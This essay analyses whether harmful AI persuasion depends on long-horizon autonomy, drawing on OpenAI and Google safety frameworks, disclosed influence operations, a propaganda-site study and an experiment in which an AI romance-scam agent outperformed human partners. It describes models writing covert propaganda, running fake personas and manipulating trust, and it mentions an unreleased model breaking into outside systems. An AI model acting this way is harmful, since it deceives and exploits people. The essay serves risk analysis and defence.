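# Routes to dangerous AI influence that bypass long-horizon autonomy

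## The claim that dangerous AI influence requires long-horizon autonomy

AI systems that write and converse can change what people believe and do, and the companies that build them have to decide when this ability calls for special precautions. One approach is to base that decision on whether an AI can carry out a long project by itself. On this view, a persuasive chatbot is a limited problem, and the serious danger begins when an AI can run an entire influence campaign without human direction.

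Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A doctor who talks a nervous patient into an operation is persuading, and so is a swindler. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. It is hard to distinguish from fair persuasion in practice, because a true statement can also exploit a fear. An influence campaign is a series of actions over time meant to change the beliefs or behaviour of chosen people, such as a country's voters or one lonely person with savings.

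Long-horizon autonomy is an AI's ability to plan and finish tasks that take a skilled person days or longer, without a person directing the steps. A model does not need it to draft a speech on request, but would need a great deal of it if told to win a referendum and left to research the voters, open accounts, write the material, watch the polls and change course when something fails.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires further safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release. Developers build their tests around these thresholds, so an ability without one tends to get less scrutiny before a model is released.

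The coupling claim holds that severe harm from AI influence depends on long-horizon autonomy, so a threshold for autonomy also covers persuasion. A developer would then need no separate persuasion threshold. But if the claim is wrong, a model could score poorly on every test of autonomy and still be dangerous.

### The argument step by step

1. A single conversation has a bounded effect. People forget, they talk to others, and they hold most of their opinions for reasons that one exchange does not touch.
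2. Severe harm therefore takes many contacts, coordinated over time. Somebody has to reach the right people, often more than once, with messages that fit together.
3. Coordination takes planning: choosing aims and targets, timing the approaches, noticing what fails.
4. An AI that cannot plan over long periods cannot do this. The danger arrives with an AI that can, and tests of autonomy will show when that is.

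This full form of the argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it appear in company policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules for catastrophic risks, describes autonomy as enabling people to run "scaled misuse" that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closer to the full argument. Its Long-range Autonomy category covers models that can carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a serious attack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into handing over access or secrets, so the definition treats persuasion as one skill within an autonomous operation.

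Both passages give a good reason to think that autonomy makes influence worse, since a campaign that needs no staff is cheap and one that repairs itself is hard to stop. The coupling claim is the stronger claim that influence without autonomy stays below the level of severe harm, and neither passage commits OpenAI to it.

Most of the argument is sensible, but step 4 assumes that the AI has to do the planning, while step 3 establishes only that someone or something must. Step 2 also conflates the number of contacts with their coordination. If a company gives one instruction to a chatbot with millions of users, each conversation will push in the same direction even though the conversations are unconnected.

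### Three versions of the claim

The claim that dangerous influence depends on autonomy can mean different things, and evidence that refutes one reading may not refute another.

**The necessity version**, the strongest reading of the claim, holds that dangerous influence requires an autonomous AI. One clear case in which AI influence caused severe harm without the AI planning the campaign would refute it. Smaller cases are weaker evidence against it because they can show that the mechanism works without autonomy, but not whether it works at the scale of a catastrophe.

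**The timing version** is the claim that dangerous influence will not arrive before autonomous AI does. The necessity version implies it, but someone could hold the timing version alone. They might grant that people with a chatbot could in principle do severe damage, and still expect autonomous systems to arrive before anyone does such damage. Serious harm from models that were poor at long tasks, or a well-measured capacity for it, would count against this version. Evidence from older models is therefore more useful here than evidence from new ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the leading laboratories' systems can now plan and conduct attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially with their safeguards lowered.

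**The detection version** is the claim that tests of autonomy will warn of dangerous influence. It matters most to someone writing a safety policy, and it requires the extra assumption that the tests measure the right thing. Tests of autonomy focus heavily on software skills. OpenAI's 2023 levels refer to coding tasks and to renting a cloud server, and a model can get much better at winning a stranger's trust without improving at either. The detection version would therefore fail if models became more persuasive while their autonomy scores stayed the same. It would also fail, less obviously, if models passed the autonomy threshold and then kept becoming more persuasive, because a threshold that has already been passed gives no further warning.

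How well the claim holds up depends on what counts as severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A rigged but peaceful election falls below that threshold, as does most fraud. At $50,000 per victim, fraud would need four million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. The necessity version is easy to defend at this threshold because investigators have hardly ever been able to trace harm on that scale to influence of any kind. If the threshold were lowered to the loss of a fair election or a few dozen deaths, many more cases could count against the claim.

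### The four tasks of a campaign

An influence campaign involves four kinds of work:

- planning, which means choosing aims, targets and timing;
- persuasion, the conversation or text itself;
- delivery, or reaching people;
- continuity, which means carrying information from one contact to the next.

Human campaigns have always divided this labour. In an election before computers, a manager planned the campaign, canvassers persuaded voters, volunteers and the post office handled delivery, and a card index of voters provided continuity. The canvassers didn't need to be able to run the campaign to do their part.

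An AI with long-horizon autonomy could do all four tasks. But there are at least three routes on which an AI that does the persuading need not do the rest, contrary to what the coupling claim implies.

| Route | Planning | Persuasion | Delivery | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the planning | People | AI, sometimes with people editing or taking over | People, through accounts, messages or advertisements they control | People and their records |
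| One system talks briefly with very many people | An operator, who may need to decide only once | AI | A platform or product that already has an audience | Hardly needed, since each conversation stands alone |
| Memory and product features supply the continuity | Possibly nobody; otherwise the designers of the product | AI | Users, who come back on their own | Stored memories and chat histories |

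In every route, the AI does the persuading. The routes differ in what replaces long-horizon autonomy, and therefore in what would stop them. If people do the planning, investigators can look for those people. If one system speaks to millions, investigators can monitor the instructions it works under. If users return on their own to a product that remembers them, there may be no campaign in the ordinary sense, because nobody chose a target or an aim.

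The word "campaign" does not quite fit that last possibility. A defender of the coupling claim could reply that influence without an aim is accidental, and that accidental effects push in different directions and cancel out. Sometimes they will, but not if the same product feature pushes many users the same way, and researchers would need to measure whether it does.

### Persuasion tools that are not agents

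The idea that AI could do serious harm through influence without being an agent (a system that pursues goals through its own actions) predates today's chatbots. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he labelled as speculation, was subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

Several of the tools he imagined leave most of a campaign to people. An "analyzer" helps a political campaign or an advertiser sort audiences and test messages. A "feeder" is a recommendation algorithm that selects what people read. A "coach" suggests what its user should say next in a conversation, based on the conversation's history and any other information the user provides about the other person. The user does the planning and speaks to the target, and the coach contributes only skill in persuasion.

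Kokotajlo thought such tools might become powerful before general AI, because persuading people does not require general intelligence. He also argued that past propagandists learned slowly from poor feedback, while a system with access to millions of conversations can quickly find out which approach works on which sort of person. In his view, even a coach that made its user's requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

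He had a gradual harm in mind. Ideological movements would use the tools to keep their members loyal and to recruit outsiders. The world would end up with fewer and stronger ideologies, and society would get worse at noticing and solving its problems, including those of AI. He thought this could also raise the risk of revolutions, terrorism and a third world war. But he expected slow progress and improving defences, and a real but not massive decline in how well people reason together.

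A reader asked Kokotajlo why he had called this a takeover, since the essay seemed to describe something that makes other disasters more likely. He answered that the subtitle "was a mistake in retrospect", but he kept the argument. He wrote that a world in which an ideology uses AI tools to entrench itself could still count as a takeover, though a weird case in which the AIs are neither agents nor general intelligences. In another comment, he imagined people who foolishly use a persuasion tool on themselves and then do all the planning and strategy for the goal it has given them. He called that example very unrealistic, but it raises the possibility, which the coupling claim leaves out, that the people an AI has persuaded can do the planning.

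The essay contains no measurements, so it cannot refute any version of the claim. It does challenge the necessity version by describing a path to large harm in which no AI plans anything. Someone who holds that version could reply that a decline in public reasoning is not comparable to thousands of deaths. Whether this reply works depends on how much weight to give indirect harm. If worse public debate makes a war more likely, it can contribute to real deaths, but the causal chain from chatbot to war is too long for any pre-release test to trace.

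### OpenAI: a separate category, then none

OpenAI initially treated persuasion and autonomy as separate dangers. Its December 2023 framework listed four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each category had four risk levels.

| Level | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single steps on explicit instruction |
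| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or as a talk with an ordinary person | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest | Survives and copies itself with minimal instruction, escapes its developer's security, or does AI research unaided |

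The persuasion column includes no criteria for task length or unsupervised work. OpenAI defined the levels by the quality of human persuasion that a model could produce at almost no cost. It compared the medium level to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which leaves the employer to decide what the workers do.

The release rule also treated the categories separately. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and a rise in any one category was enough to trigger its commitments. OpenAI's reason was that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, which is close to a direct denial of the detection version of the claim. OpenAI added that the categories were likely to interact, which both sides can accept.

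The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI now tracked a risk only if it met five criteria: there was a plausible path to severe harm, the ability could be measured, the threat was severe by the company's definition, the harm could not have been caused with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm, and added that many of the challenges call for society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, assigned persuasion to other measures: the company's specification for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

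This argument differs from the coupling claim, since none of the five criteria concerns whether a model works alone. The coupling claim is also hard to read into the decision because the same revision took long-range autonomy off the tracked list. OpenAI made it a "research category", an area the company studies without a fixed threshold, on the ground that the threat models were not yet mature enough. Without a threshold, the autonomy category could hardly serve as a safeguard against dangerous persuasion. The revision did move toward coupling in one detail. OpenAI had placed its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion in 2023, and in 2025 it included social engineering in its definition of autonomy.

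Critics objected at once, citing the severity of the risk and the timing of the decision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, collected several of their responses. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the decision was a mistake at a time when language models were growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it.

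A safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change. He found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. His point about measurement is strong, since testing whether a model would swing an election is harder than testing whether it can find a software flaw. But terms of service bind customers, so they do little about influence that comes from how a company designs its own product, and they do not reach people who use someone else's model.

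In its criteria, OpenAI measured harm by total casualties and financial losses across a society, while Radsch's objection was about what persuasion can do to the person being persuaded. A policy based on those totals will tend to miss harm to scattered individuals, even with better testing.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and argued that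 monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. The tiers for loss of control measure autonomy, up to models that work alone for long periods, but none of them triggers safeguards against manipulation.

The company then began rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared to be reaching the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, set out a plan built on monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing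 frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards at each stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release. It remains unclear whether the rewritten framework will again include a category for persuasion.

### Google: an exploratory threshold for manipulation

Google, which develops the Gemini models, has kept a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a "critical capability level" for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with them, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before an outside release, such a model would need safeguards and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

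The wording does not require the model to plan anything. Google sets each level by working out the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimal set of abilities a model must have to cause it, so leaving autonomy out of the manipulation level implies that a model could do severe harm without it. Google does say it will consider general abilities such as agency and tool use when assessing any risk, so autonomy may still affect its judgment of a particular model. It also marks the level as exploratory and describes research on manipulation as a severe risk as nascent. The level is a considered guess about where danger might lie, and is weak evidence that the danger exists.

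The framework has a separate part for machine-learning research, with two levels. A model reaches one when its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. These are the levels that would catch long-horizon autonomy, at least of a technical kind, and neither involves persuasion.

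Google recommends security level 2+ for manipulation, as it does for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The security levels concern how well a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are protected against theft. Level 2+ builds on the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. For the research levels, Google recommends stronger security, at levels 3 and 4. It stops at 2+ for manipulation because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. It argues that both count against security measures that would substantially hold back innovation.

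Google's argument from velocity resembles OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy. It also shares a premise with the coupling claim, that influence does its damage over time. Under the coupling claim, the AI must therefore be able to sustain a long effort, whereas Google infers that society has time to respond. Google's inference holds only if somebody notices the influence, and private conversations and covert accounts leave little for the public to see while there is still time to respond.

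Google classifies its manipulation level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical abilities to cause harm. The level therefore assumes that someone intends harm. It clearly covers a group that already has a plan and wants a model to do the writing, but it is poorly suited to influence that results from a product's design, without a hostile user.

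## Covert influence operations planned by people and written by AI

A covert influence operation is an influence campaign whose organisers hide who they are or what they want. Lawful campaigns that use chatbots openly and criminals who use AI for fraud divide the work between people and AI in similar ways. Covert operations have an unusually detailed public record because AI companies and academics look for them and publish what they find.

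Before language models, influence operations needed a large staff to write their content. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the peak of its campaign around the 2016 US election, and posted them across 470 pages, accounts and groups. The posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though researchers still debate what effect they had. A model that could write posts would have replaced many of those 400 people without doing any of their managers' work.

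### A commercial operation with over 100 personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early example of that replacement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned a customer who sold "influence-as-a-service" to clients in several countries. The customer ran over 100 Facebook and X accounts, each with an invented persona and political alignment. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported from Anthropic's fuller account that the service had run at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others backed political figures in Kenya and Albanian figures in a European country. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm who had paid for them.

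The aims came from the clients' interests, and the operator built a separate set of narratives for each client. Claude handled the persuasion by helping to create the personas, writing replies in their voices and languages, and writing prompts for image generators. The operator delivered the content through its accounts. Structured records stored each persona's attributes, past engagement and themes, and the operator's software could update them across many accounts at once. With these records, a model can keep a persona consistent without remembering its earlier posts.

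Claude also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, which is why Anthropic described it as an "orchestrator". Choosing which posts to answer is a form of targeting, so the model did some of the planning. But for each persona and post, it only had to pick one of four actions, which takes a single step and no long-range plan. The decisions added up to a campaign because people had already written the client's interests into the personas.

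This counts directly against step 4 of the argument for the coupling claim, the assumption that coordinating many contacts over time requires an AI that can plan over long periods. Here most of the coordination came from a set of files and a fixed list of options. However, Anthropic called such systems semi-autonomous and expected more of them as AI agents improve, so autonomy could well make the same service cheaper or larger.

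The operation's effect is unknown. Its accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but an engagement could be as slight as a like on a stranger's post. None of its content went viral, but the operator seems not to have wanted that and aimed instead for long-lasting engagement that promoted moderate political views.

### Ten operations disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine more influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed a network built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Both companies rated the operations' reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

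| Operation | Who set the aim | What the AI did | Audience reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator in a Russian state operation | Turned talking points into scripts, posts and briefings; drafted staff contracts and scored employees' articles | Daily FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets; Category Four |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency, apparently for paying clients | Wrote or rewrote articles, of which the sites published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement; Category Two |
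| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company that sold influence | Built tools to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts; rewrote news and invented dossiers | No evidence of spread to real communities; Category Two |
| Russian state media | Editors, staff and contractors | Turned source material into articles, captions and broadcast scripts | From about 2,000 views for one Telegram post to live broadcast; no category given |
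| Iranian propaganda bodies | Officials and staff at three state-aligned institutions | Drafted campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards; Category Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One operator who favoured the Awami League party | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels and platforms; Category Three |
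| Iranian opposition in exile | People linked to the exile group MEK | Impersonated a real activist in live chats, profiled people in Iran and wrote posts | The group's own media and supporting accounts; Category Two |
| Kenyan political posts | One operator, client unknown | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | No real people, in Anthropic's judgment; Category One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, testimony for a UN meeting, and profiles of politicians and journalists | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms; Category Three |
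| International Burke Institute | Unidentified operators in Russia | Wrote posts and replies, made logos and summarised channels' activity | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each; low end of Category Three |

Neither company measured a change in opinions or votes in any of these cases. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure, and inflating such numbers was part of the operators' business.

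In all ten operations, people chose the cause, and none began with an AI acting without direction. In the Kenyan case, the operator had settled the topic, the talking points and the hashtags before opening Claude. In the Central African case, Anthropic concluded from reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning took place offline. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT even more narrowly, to write promotional posts. The institute's website, registered in February 2025, relied mainly on stolen articles. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and OpenAI's models had not produced that either.

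The Iranian institutions delegated more to AI, using Claude to draft doctrine manuals, schedules for amplifying messages and a nine-part international portfolio. Anthropic thought this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Another OpenAI report from 2026 describes operators who used AI to help plan the use of fake personas on Facebook. In some cases, then, AI did a growing share of the staff work, including some of the planning, while people chose the aims and could reject drafts. This is still far from an AI that runs a campaign by itself, since a model can draft in one sitting a plan that others carry out over months.

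Some of the operations also ran for long periods with little attention. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts each time it ran. Other software turned the output into videos and queued them on YouTube months in advance. People linked to the MEK shared an AI agent whose memory files held instructions, approved sources and doctrine, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session. The Bangladeshi system had no long-horizon autonomy, because it kept running only on a timetable. The MEK's agent comes closer, but a committee reviewed its output and people maintained its instructions. An observer might mistake either system for one with long-horizon autonomy.

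Reach depended far more on how the content was delivered than on the AI. The French agency had about 70 websites, 70 matching accounts and more than 250 accounts posting comments, and still found almost no audience. The coordinator in the Central African Republic had a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach in operations that could use state media. An autonomous AI without an audience would have faced the same problem as the French agency. The radio case is limited evidence about AI because the station already had listeners and Claude mainly saved labour.

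In the cyberattack section of its report, Anthropic made a general point against the coupling claim, writing that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". Autonomy made attacks faster and larger, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Influence may work differently, because a stolen database is an immediate loss, while a propaganda article may have no effect.

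### A before-and-after study of one propaganda site

Investigators usually see an operation only after it has adopted AI, which makes it hard to know what the AI contributed. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DC Weekly, a fake American news site, before and after it adopted AI. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation.

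Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. They then switched to rewriting stories with a language model. The date is clear because the copying stopped then and the model's notes began to appear in published articles. One note mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3, and others revealed instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans.

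The researchers downloaded the site's nearly complete archive and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The baseline is the busier part of the earlier period, because output had slumped in the two months before the switch and comparing against the slump would have exaggerated the effect.

They also looked at what the articles covered. A statistical model divided each article among 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of that division:

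H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for a single-topic article and rises as the article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and Wack and colleagues concluded that the site had broadened its coverage. This evidence is indirect, because a site could cover many more subjects in single-topic articles without raising its average entropy. Other results support the conclusion better. The operators began to draw on mainstream outlets such as Fox News, because the model could add the slant that the originals lacked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

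To test persuasion, the team randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 American adults recruited online. Participants read articles from before or after the switch, then rated their agreement with the main argument and the credibility of the site, each from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a 0–1 scale, which was also not significant (P = 0.513).

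The result fits with an earlier experiment. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda, and that it could sometimes match the foreign propagandists' originals when a person improved the prompts or selected the best output. Both experiments measured agreement just after reading, among people who had been asked to read, so they provide little evidence about readers who scroll past or about what anyone believed a month later. With only 20 articles, Wack and colleagues could also have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness, and they could not rule out that the operators changed something else in September 2023, such as their staffing.

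Even so, the study is useful evidence on the timing version of the claim. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and could not have run a project of any length, yet a model by that name helped a working propaganda outlet more than double its output with no detectable loss of quality. A test of autonomy would have missed this effect, but cheaper propaganda is some way short of severe harm.

DC Weekly helped to spread over a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media, including members of the US Congress. People chose the invented stories, while the rewritten news around them made the site look genuine. Soon after the site was exposed, similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

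### The Talarico video: AI products as the means of delivery

In all the cases described so far, someone had to distribute the AI's work to readers. In October 2026, AI products helped distribute such work for a Russia-linked group that did not control them.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real former student told fact-checkers he was not the man in the video.

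The network-analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DC Weekly study, noticed that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that the video was probably AI-generated. He called a companion video about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake". A week later, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

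The morning after the release, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview (the summary above Google's search results) and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed this to a data void, which occurs when a claim is too new for reliable sources to have covered it. With no authoritative rebuttal available yet, the tools answered from the material the operators had put online. She argued that a chatbot gives such a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

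Brandt also thought that a chatbot could carry a claim to a much broader audience than a post could. This is less certain, because a chatbot reaches only the people who ask, and the number who asked about Talarico that morning is unknown. She doubted that Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots deliberately, but other Russian operators apparently have. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported research by the laboratory CASM Technology in which chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

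Chatbots do much better in some tests. In one that NPR ran with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, though AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. But NewsGuard had already checked the claims, so the chatbots had a better chance of finding a correction. Corrections do not always help, and the problem extends beyond two companies. Decode39, a news site, described a NewsGuard audit in which Claude repeated Russian falsehoods.

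The first hours after false content appears matter most in an election, because some people vote before a correction is published. This weakens Google's argument that society has time to respond to manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI found influence operations by investigating suspicious accounts, but that method can miss a campaign. Once the Talarico video was online, the people asking Gemini about it could be ordinary voters, and investigating their accounts would not reveal the campaign behind it.

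### Whether small audiences mean little danger

Someone could accept everything above and still think the coupling claim survives. If people with AI writers keep producing websites that nobody reads, human planning may never lead to severe harm, and there is no need to worry until AI is autonomous. Considerable evidence supports this view. Anthropic reported that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and none of the ten operations went above Category Four. None of the ten cases shows severe harm, even by the lower bar OpenAI set in May 2026.

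This evidence covers only the operations that were caught. AI companies monitor the writing of the material but see little of what happens once an operation is live. They often close an account before the operation has built an audience, so small reach is partly a result of early detection. They also cannot see people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Operators careful enough to stay hidden may also be better at the rest of the operation.

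This reply is right about reach, but it cannot establish that large hidden successes exist. Investigators found the Internet Research Agency, DC Weekly and the Talarico video by a different path, after their material had spread, so this sample is biased towards wide reach. These cases show that operations planned by people can reach hundreds of thousands or many millions, but they do not show how many people changed their minds or votes. Drozdiak notes that this is hard to find out partly because an operation may aim to shift opinion on a broad topic, such as support for Ukraine, with no single race in which to look for the effect.

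Small audiences are also weak evidence for the coupling claim in particular. If covert operations fail because nobody trusts or notices new accounts, greater autonomy would help only if an AI could build an audience, which it might. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak that his main concern was AI agents running a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. But operators can also reach an audience without autonomous AI, by buying a radio station or waiting for a chatbot to repeat a rumour.

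Reach is a poor measure of harm when the target is one person. The MEK-linked operators used Claude to hold live conversations with an activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They also grouped people inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. In the Central African Republic, the operators asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, but if it had complied, someone could have been killed even if only a few members of the security forces had read the accusation.

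## Romance scams in which AI holds the conversation

A romance scam needs only one person who trusts a stranger enough to send money. In romance-baiting, which criminal syndicates run largely from compounds in Southeast Asia, the stranger poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months before recommending a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Winning that trust takes many contacts in a deliberate order, so the coupling claim implies that only an AI that can plan could win it.

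*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) divides the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and find out who has money and who is lonely. In the "line", they write to the promising ones every day, invent a life story and casually mention that they invest. In the "sinker", a senior operator moves the victim onto a fake trading platform that displays invented profits and often allows a small withdrawal as proof. Fees and "system errors" then block larger withdrawals until the victim gives up or runs out of money.

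People do most of the planning before the first message. Managers supply the personas, the scripts and the answers to common objections. One trafficking survivor had to play a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask about the details. Workers collect a target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. Once the target trusts them, workers hand the conversation to someone more senior, so they don't choose when to ask for money. 127 of the study's 145 insiders described this handoff.

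### What insiders said about AI

The researchers interviewed those insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, while the other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology.

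Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that a language model could readily take over. The figure counts staff in a single division, so it does not measure how much this work contributes to a scam's success.

From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they asked reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, adjust the tone of a message or draft a reply from a pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported an AI running the whole line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

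### A week of conversation with an AI partner

To test whether an AI could handle the line stage, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. The volunteers believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days they exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI. The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed agendas based on scam playbooks, and the conversations stayed platonic.

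A chatbot alone would have answered too fast, written too neatly and lost track of the days, so the team built software around it. Each morning the software assembled a prompt from the persona's backstory, instructions for that day, summaries of the earlier days and the last 20 messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the replies and GPT-4o wrote the summaries. The software then split long replies into several shorter messages, added typos and delays, and kept the agent offline overnight. After a long silence, the agent sent a check-in if a model judged that the participant seemed open to more conversation.

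The agenda built towards a request to install an app. On day four the agent pretended to be ill. On day five it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the participant to install that app, which was real, harmless and little known. The human partners asked participants to install a puzzle app instead.

About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the AI's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. Participants also gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007), with the clearest advantage in emotional trust and a sense of connection. The difference was not statistically significant on two other scales, which covered reliability and trust in online settings.

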